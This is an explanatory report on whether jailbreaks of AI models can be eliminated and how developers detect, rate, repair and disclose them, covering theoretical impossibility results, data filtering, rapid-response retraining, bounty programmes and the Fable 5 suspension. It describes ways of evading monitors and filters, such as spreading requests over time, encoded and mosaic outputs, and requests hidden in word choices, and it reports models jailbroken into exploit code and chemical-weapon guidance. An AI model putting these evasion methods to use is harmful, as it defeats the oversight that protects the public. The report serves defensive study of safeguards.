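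Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can do so, for example after an automated system has flagged possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Some would have had to notify their own clients and change contracts before another company could store their data. Others work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI continued to offer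 zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

The length of the retention period is also open to question. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without showing that the period had to be 30 days. A patient attacker could exploit any fixed period by spreading requests over a longer time. In the earlier example, someone who made six harmful requests in each of five months would have less than a 1% chance of collecting five flags in any one month.

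Some kinds of memory require much less data than others. A rule that counts flags needs only the classifier's results, which Anthropic has kept even for customers with zero data retention. Magnet's inventory could in principle consist of ones and zeros, with no text. But a monitor that rereads suspicious prompts together needs the full prompts, and so does a human reviewer checking whether a flag was correct.

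#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the 30 days of data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of misuse. A public beta followed in November. According to Metz, the cloud service occasionally runs the software for a 15-minute scan.

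When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case for the customer's security team. The report contains no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the conversations, so the customer's staff have to investigate.

This arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim, such as when someone steals a password or an agent exceeds its instructions. The customer wants to find the problem, and its staff know what normal activity looks like. The arrangement is weaker if the people misusing the model control the customer's account, because they would be reviewing their own behaviour. Anthropic would still have its alert and could question or suspend the customer, but it could not check the evidence itself. The monitor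 built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues is designed to connect an attacker's activity at different companies, which should also be harder if each customer's data is kept separate.

Anthropic describes the privacy as equal to zero data retention. This is true in that Anthropic holds no copy and its staff cannot read the conversations. But the new system leaves the customer with a 30-day archive that it must pay to store and protect from thieves, while zero data retention leaves no stored copy.

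Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. During those months, it could still screen their individual requests but could not later compare the text of one session with another.

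## Whether jailbreaks can be eliminated

A developer could eliminate jailbreaks by making a model refuse every request, but nobody would use it. Letting users choose only from a list of prompts whose answers people had already checked would keep the model slightly useful, but it would then be little more than a large lookup table. The important question is whether a model can answer freely worded questions, including ones about biology and computer security, without giving harmful help in response to any prompt.

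Jailbreaks probably can't be eliminated from a general-purpose model. Three theoretical papers support this view, but each proves something narrower than "jailbreaks are inevitable", and some of their assumptions don't hold for real safeguards. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training avoids much of the problem, but only for some kinds of harm.

### What a guarantee would require

With a perfect judge of harm, a guarantee would be easy. Let *M(p)* be the model's answer to prompt *p*, let *J* be a judge that returns 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others, and let *s₀* be a harmless refusal. The system then returns:

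*s₀ if J(M(p)) = 1, and M(p) otherwise*

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) points out that no prompt can get a harmful answer out of this system. But real judges are classifiers that make mistakes, which an attacker can search for.

Testing can reveal a jailbreak but cannot prove that a system has none, because that would require trying every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. The same paper proves that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a developer's fixed list of defences includes one that is safe against all prompts. A "no" is easy to check if someone supplies, for each defence, a prompt that beats it, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming a "yes". This result concerns the worst case, and a particular system could be easier to verify.

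Some defences, such as erase-and-check, have provable guarantees, but these hold only for attacks that fit their assumptions. Pratap and colleagues tested a detector based on a statistical rule that provably detects a change in a stream of data about as fast as possible. It flagged only 12% of successful jailbreaks, because the attackers had split their requests so that the change it was designed to detect never appeared.

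### Behaviour that remains possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, a long enough prompt can bring that behaviour out. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, *P₋*, and a well-behaved one, *P₊*:

*P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊*

The weight *α* is the share of the ill-behaved component before the model receives a prompt. Safety training can make *α* very small, but the theorem applies unless *α* is exactly zero.

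The proof treats a prompt as evidence about which component is writing. Suppose the prompt consists of sentences that the ill-behaved component would be likely to produce. Each sentence makes it more probable that this component wrote the text so far, so the model gives it more weight when continuing. If each sentence adds at least *β* units of evidence on average, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component grow by a factor of about *e^β* per sentence. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

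*n = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β*

Here *ε* is how close the model's behaviour has to come to that of the ill-behaved component.

In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/*α*) was between 18 and 30 and *β* between 5 and 20. A value of 18 means that the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With *β* at 5 and *ε* at 0.1, a prompt of a little over four sentences would still be enough. Making *α* a million times smaller would add fewer than three sentences. Training that only makes bad behaviour rarer therefore gives little protection against someone trying to cause it.

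The researchers tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat, using prompts written by a copy of the model that they had trained to be disagreeable. The original model turned disagreeable after roughly the three sentences they had predicted. A safety instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. The theory predicts that an attacker needs more text in a conversation, because each refusal is evidence for the well-behaved component.

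Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. But with *β* at 5, the formula requires 100 sentences only if *α* is about one in 10²¹⁵. A limit low enough to help at realistic values would also stop users from asking about a document.

#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to a model without filters or monitors. The proof uses prompts made of text that the ill-behaved component would write, and an input filter should often recognise such text. An attacker who disguises the text may still succeed, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

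The experiments also tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which almost any model can express. A prompt can change which tendencies a model shows, but it can't bring out facts the model never learned. It is also uncertain whether real models divide into two such components. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a model, so they used specially trained models instead.

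### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Because language models read and write programs, no filter can correctly sort every program they handle into harmful and harmless.

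Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter that blocks every program it can't verify as safe could be completely safe, though it would produce more false positives. Antivirus software is subject to the same theoretical limit and is still useful.

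#### Encoded answers

Another of their proofs does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule the user supplies, and that the filter sees only the result. An encoded harmful text is still harmful if the user can decode it. Any innocent-looking text could be a forbidden text rewritten by some rule. A filter that doesn't know the user's rule can't exclude this possibility, so it must either allow everything or block everything.

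The result applies only to filters that check the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues state that it does not cover systems that check the request and the answer together, and that they did not consider methods that read the model's internal state. Anthropic's newer classifiers use both approaches, although an attacker may be able to disguise the instruction to encode the answer.

The proof also allows rules that no attacker would have. A rule that turns one particular poem into one recipe has to contain the recipe, so anyone who knows the rule already has the recipe and doesn't need the model. A real attacker needs a general code that the model can apply accurately, and the output will often look encoded, so a filter could block it by default.

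#### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", which obtain a forbidden text *w* as a set of permitted pieces *e₁* to *eₙ*. The user then combines them according to a structure *S*:

*w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)*

This argument applies to any filter, however accurate, that judges each exchange separately. Even a system that can give only two answers could leak a forbidden text, because each answer can stand for a 0 or a 1. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests. An attacker would have to send them all without the developer noticing, and the model would have to follow the instructions perfectly each time.

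Real attackers ask for pieces much larger than single letters, and the experiments on split tasks show that this can work well. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, so the method is most useful to people who already have some expertise.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, where perfect detection is rarely possible. They recommend controlling who can use a model and which tools and data it can reach. The vetted access that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer follows the same principle.

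### Filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, no prompt filter can both run much faster than the model and catch every harmful prompt. Their proof constructs such a model, along with prompts that the model has time to interpret but a much faster filter does not.

A language model writes by using random numbers to choose among likely next words. In the proof, the attacker replaces those numbers with an encrypted harmful request. Well-encrypted data looks random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other text written by a language model. The specially built model recovers the numbers from the words, decrypts the request and carries it out.

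A filter could follow the same steps, so the attacker locks the key inside a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of computation to solve. The solution is:

*r^(2ᵗ) mod n*

To calculate this, the solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The number *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Cryptographers know of no shortcut for a solver who doesn't have these primes, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the previous result.

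The attacker can take a shortcut because they chose the primes. Suppose *n* is 77, or 7 × 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times to calculate 2¹⁰²⁴ mod 77. Someone who knows them can divide the exponent 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use only the remainder, 4, which gives 2⁴, or 16. In a real puzzle, *n* would have hundreds of digits, and *t* would be large enough that the model could finish but a filter with much less time to compute could not.

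As far as anyone has reported, neither of 2026's upsets undermines this assumption. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, but the proof does not use that hypothesis. Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December, but the Financial Times reported that these do not break RSA-2048, which relies on the same kind of number as the assumption.

#### How far the proof applies to real models

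Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. No ordinary model looks for encrypted requests in the word choices of a prompt. But they argue that weaknesses that seemed contrived have been exploited before. In 2016, a thief stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had considered theoretical.

The theorem supports Wei and colleagues' advice to make safeguards about as sophisticated as the model. But the theorem covers only filters that read just the prompt. The constructed model's answer is not disguised, so a filter that reads answers could still catch it. A probe might also detect the request once the model has decrypted it. Ball and colleagues state that their results concern filters without access to the model's internals.

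They have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that use more computation than the model, but assumes that neither the model nor the filter can measure how harmful an answer is. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a computable measure of harm would itself be a filter. The assumption suits harms that are hard to see, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It suits weapon instructions much less well, because an expert can usually recognise them.

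#### Filters that rewrite prompts

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related limit for defences that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Suppose the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *v*. Because it also leaves *v* unchanged, both *u* and *v* come out as *v*, and the difference between them is lost.

A rewriting defence that keeps all the information in every prompt therefore can't remove every unsafe answer. Rewriting defences can still be useful, because they work by discarding the harmful part of a prompt. But any system that looks for attackers has to read the original prompt.

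### The parallel with image classifiers

Image classifiers have a similar weakness, which researchers have studied for longer. In 2013, they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

More than a decade of work has reduced the problem without solving it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported a new record on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Their best classifier labelled about 74% correctly under attack, whereas the best ordinary classifiers label nearly all unaltered pictures correctly. They predicted that more computation would raise the figure only slowly, to a ceiling of about 90%. People would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks change what a picture shows.

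The comparison with image classifiers suggests that jailbreaks will not disappear just because models get larger. Attackers have more freedom against a chatbot, because they can write anything, whereas in the image test they may change each pixel only slightly. But defenders have more options too, since a chatbot doesn't have to answer every request the way the classifier has to label every picture. It can refuse, pass the request to another model or report the account. The attacker also needs a detailed and correct answer from the chatbot, which is harder to get than a wrong label.

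### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. Developers can therefore remove documents about dangerous subjects from the pretraining data, which gives protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training documents for terms taken from about 24,000 biology papers. In one version, they removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of all documents. In another, for the final stage of training, a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

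The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also held up well against prompts designed to draw the knowledge out. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect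 on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than the ones tested.

Rathi and Radford also found that a model doesn't need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

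According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

#### How easily training restores the knowledge

Anyone with an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing material. Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but later results make that claim look too strong.

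| Study | What the model lacked | Further training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Up to about 300 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering alone | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter protein model | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

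The token counts are not directly comparable because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how well models predicted medical text. Glarou and Jaggi also used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. This made the knowledge 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did, but two million tokens is only about 15 to 20 books' worth of text.

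Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Filtering viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

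That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Real instructions for weapons would probably be harder to collect. Data is a much smaller obstacle for viral proteins, because public databases contain their sequences.

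These costs matter less for models such as Claude and GPT-5.6, which run on computers the attacker doesn't control. A customer with a jailbreak can change the prompt but not the model's parameters, so filtering should protect a hosted model better than the table suggests.

#### Where filtering stops working

A customer can still put the missing information into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects, prevented the models from using the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

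O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if its user could have found and read the same passage. This argument is less convincing for a highly capable model, which might also explain the passage, correct mistakes in it and help when an experiment fails.

Filtering also seems to work only for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. It is probably poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks too, because finding a software flaw depends on general programming skill, which a model also needs to write and repair software.

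Even for biology, filters remove useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the material it was meant to catch, but that material made up only 44% of what it removed. The paper proposes training a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in particular parameters, which the developer can then delete. The developer could also offer vetted biologists a version that keeps the knowledge.

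None of these experiments used a model nearly as capable as the strongest current systems. A model that reasons well might work out some of the missing facts from its remaining knowledge of biology and chemistry, and tests on small models can't rule this out.

### What developers and researchers disagree about

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It aims to make them hard to find and narrow in effect, and to discover the major ones before criminals do. OpenAI takes a similar view of universal jailbreaks. Both companies' own test results support this view, though both have an interest in a standard that tolerates some failures.

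Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who runs Gray Swan AI, said in a New York Times article that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". He added that determined people can get past them, sometimes without much effort.

FAR.AI sounds more optimistic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls security today "a choice, not a limit of technology". It describes every weakness it found as fixable, because each belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists.

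None of them claims that developers can eliminate jailbreaks. FAR.AI also states that an attacker who spends enough can break any leading model, and its optimism is about stopping known attacks on poorly defended models. The evidence supports that optimism, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood attacks that broke the models from Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. It does not show that known engineering can stop new attacks. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new attacks that worked on GPT-5.6, even after OpenAI had blocked the earlier ones.

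Fredrikson and FAR.AI differ mainly in which systems they emphasise. The claim that safeguards can be bypassed "without significant effort" is much truer of the weakest models in FAR.AI's test than of Claude Fable 5.

A deeper disagreement is about where protection should come from. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that the model needs good judgement of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse, but both have relied heavily on separate classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. The theorem shows that such filters can't provide a guarantee for every possible model. The companies are trying to make attacks harder, and the large differences between models in FAR.AI's test show that they can do this without a guarantee.

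## Finding, grading and repairing jailbreaks after release

Developers probably can't eliminate jailbreaks, so it matters a lot who finds each new one first. Suppose ten people are equally likely to be first, and eight of them would report the technique to the developer while two would use it for crime. The developer then has an 80% chance of hearing about it before a criminal finds it. If half of the eight decide not to report it, that leaves four people who would report it and two criminals, so the chance falls to 67%.

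A fast repair also limits the damage when a criminal finds a jailbreak first. Someone who needs three weeks of help from a model but loses the jailbreak after two days gets only about a tenth of that help. Fast repair is much less useful when a single answer is enough to do serious harm.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers blocked nearly all further uses of a jailbreak after seeing one example of it, though variations of it got through more often. In the best-known real case, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline for 19 days.

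### The repair loop

A repair begins with a report, which may come from a customer, a paid tester, the developer's own automated search or a monitor that reviews old conversations. The developer's staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak several times to see how reliable it is, because a prompt that worked once may fail the next nine times. They also try it on other requests to see whether it is narrow or universal.

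The developer next generates variants of the jailbreak, because a classifier trained on a single prompt might learn to recognise only that prompt, which an attacker could reword in a minute. A language model can write hundreds of prompts that use the same technique for different harmful requests. The developer retrains the classifier on these and on harmless prompts, so that it also learns what to let through.

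Before releasing the new classifier, the developer should rerun the old attacks, because retraining can make the classifier worse at catching attacks it used to catch. The developer should also check for new false alarms on ordinary traffic. OpenAI described a similar routine for GPT-5.6, in which it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a protection and tests again.

### An early test of rapid response

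*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a defence can adapt after seeing only a few successful attacks. It used six published jailbreak techniques from several of the main families, including gradual steering, long contexts full of examples, and disguise. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as an input filter.

For each technique, another language model summarised the example and then imitated it for different harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts in total. The researchers compared five ways to use the results:

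- retraining the guard model on them
- writing rules that match patterns in the text
- training a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
- showing the guard model the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the end of the user's prompt

They then tested each defence with harmful requests it had not seen. Some used the original techniques, and others used altered versions, such as a different way of encoding the request.

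Retraining the guard worked best. With one example of each technique, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original techniques and 93.6% for the altered ones. If 500 out of 1,000 attacks had succeeded before, about two would still succeed with the original techniques and 32 with the altered ones. The text-matching rules also did well against the original techniques but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones.

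Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the guard only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over original and altered techniques. With the full set of variants, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less; the success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

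The researchers set the retrained guard to refuse about as many harmless requests as before, so a stricter threshold does not explain these results. But they trained and tested it on harmless prompts from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so it might make more mistakes on other kinds of traffic.

The experiment also did not test noticing the jailbreak, which may be the hardest step. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and they gave the defences examples of jailbreaks already known to have worked. If every monitor misses an attack, nothing prompts the company to start a repair.

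The altered techniques were also fixed in advance, but a real attacker can keep changing a technique until it works again. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how a rapid response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that this is a real problem.

### Bounties and automated search

Bounty programmes pay outsiders to find jailbreaks and report them privately. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic also offers bounties for testing its classifiers. Researchers must apply to the weapons programmes, and those accepted must sign a secrecy agreement, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), by Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a nonprofit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave, who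 heads FAR.AI.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement, but Anthropic does not pay for the reports. The company also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Paying researchers who report jailbreaks matters because a working jailbreak is valuable to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it on the black market.

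Developers can also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to do this before releasing GPT-5.6, equivalent to running 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about 29 days. It planned to continue automated testing for as long as the models were in use.

In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new attacks. GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. It is strongest at prompt injection, so its results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks by users.

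An automated search can run again after every repair, while repeating tests that often with people would be slow and expensive. But automated searches miss some jailbreaks that people find, as the AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.6 showed.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

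Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic, they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

After learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls to both models on Friday, June 12. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. It also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

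The Center for AI Safety described the order as the administration's first restriction on access to an AI company's model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

#### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The government feared that a jailbreak could give offensive cyber capabilities to people who would misuse them, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals. Anthropic's decisions gave this concern some weight, because it had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5, the public version, differed only in its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Fable 5 could also threaten national security if people could easily bypass those safeguards.

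Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything the reported jailbreak had revealed. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked only because of their safety margin.

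These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little new help. They are less informative about what else the technique might have unlocked, because a weaker model can match a stronger one on an easy problem and still fail on a hard one. However, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the original and the improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

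If Anthropic was right that weaker models could also find these vulnerabilities, the suspension did little to stop attackers from finding them, since those models remained available. It also cut off every legitimate user of Fable 5, including people using it to protect their own software.

#### The repair and the return

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

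The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The 99% figure applies to the specific technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for variations on it. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the retrained guard was much less effective once the techniques changed, so the new classifier may also miss variations on Amazon's technique more often than exact repeats.

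Anthropic also agreed to report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards.

### Two scales for severity

During the dispute, companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that this left developers unsure which reports to handle first and governments unsure when to intervene. In early July it published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

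The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, and their four axes are very similar:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's framework |
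|---|---|---|
| Help beyond what other tools provide | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of tasks the technique works for | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Effort and skill needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Final rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

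The effort axis concerns skill with AI models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking. For example, a jailbreak might take an expert in prompting hours to operate but produce attacks that even professional hackers could not write. It would score low for ease and high for capability gain.

#### From scores to a rating

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

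Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another unsolved problem.

The Forum's framework scores each axis from zero to three. It groups the first two axes as severity and the other two as likelihood, then combines the two groups. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should prevent a jailbreak from getting a high rating merely because it is easy to find and use. With a simple sum, high scores on the other axes can partly offset a small capability gain.

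A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful. The Forum's example is using a jailbroken model to overwhelm a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so the model adds nothing unless it makes the attacks more effective. The company should still deal with the jailbreak under its ordinary policies.

### How a rating falls over time

Anthropic illustrates the importance of timing with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a high rating. If a jailbroken model found it today, the gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

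A rating is therefore valid only for the date it was assigned. Rating jailbreaks this way helps in deciding what to repair first, since blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. It also follows the argument Anthropic made about Fable 5 in June. By Anthropic's account of the weaker models, Amazon's technique would have scored at or near zero for capability gain.

But a moving baseline can also excuse weak safeguards. If five companies sell models that give the same dangerous help, each can correctly say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other four provide. The least protected model could then determine how seriously every company treats the problem. Because the ratings measure what one jailbreak adds, governments would still need to measure separately what attackers can do with all the available tools together.

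### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The security industry has used CVSS for nearly two decades, and Resilient Cyber argues that its history is a warning. It gave companies a common language, but many also used the scores to decide which flaws to repair first. Research found that using severity scores alone to measure risk was no better than picking flaws at random.

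The main problem with a severity score is that it does not show whether criminals are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected system. The US government has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that takes more of these factors into account.

A developer's rating of a jailbreak technique is incomplete because only the business using the model knows what the model can access. The same technique is much more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's servers than against a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

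Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should own the scale by which others judge their models. It prefers an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and has an interest in its success, but the concern is reasonable because a low severity rating makes a company look safer and gives it more time to respond.

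### The dispute over disclosure

A severity scale is useful only if jailbreak reports reach the people who can act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the reports often do not, because many companies have no suitable channel for them, existing channels usually require secrecy, and companies grade the reports themselves.

#### Missing channels

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a technique or learn whether anyone had acted on the report. They also dispute Google's reason, because researchers have shown that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.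 The 2024 experiment supports their argument for known techniques, but it does not show that such repairs last.

SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular failure to respond. Researchers also face legal risks, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the company's rules, and the legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks.

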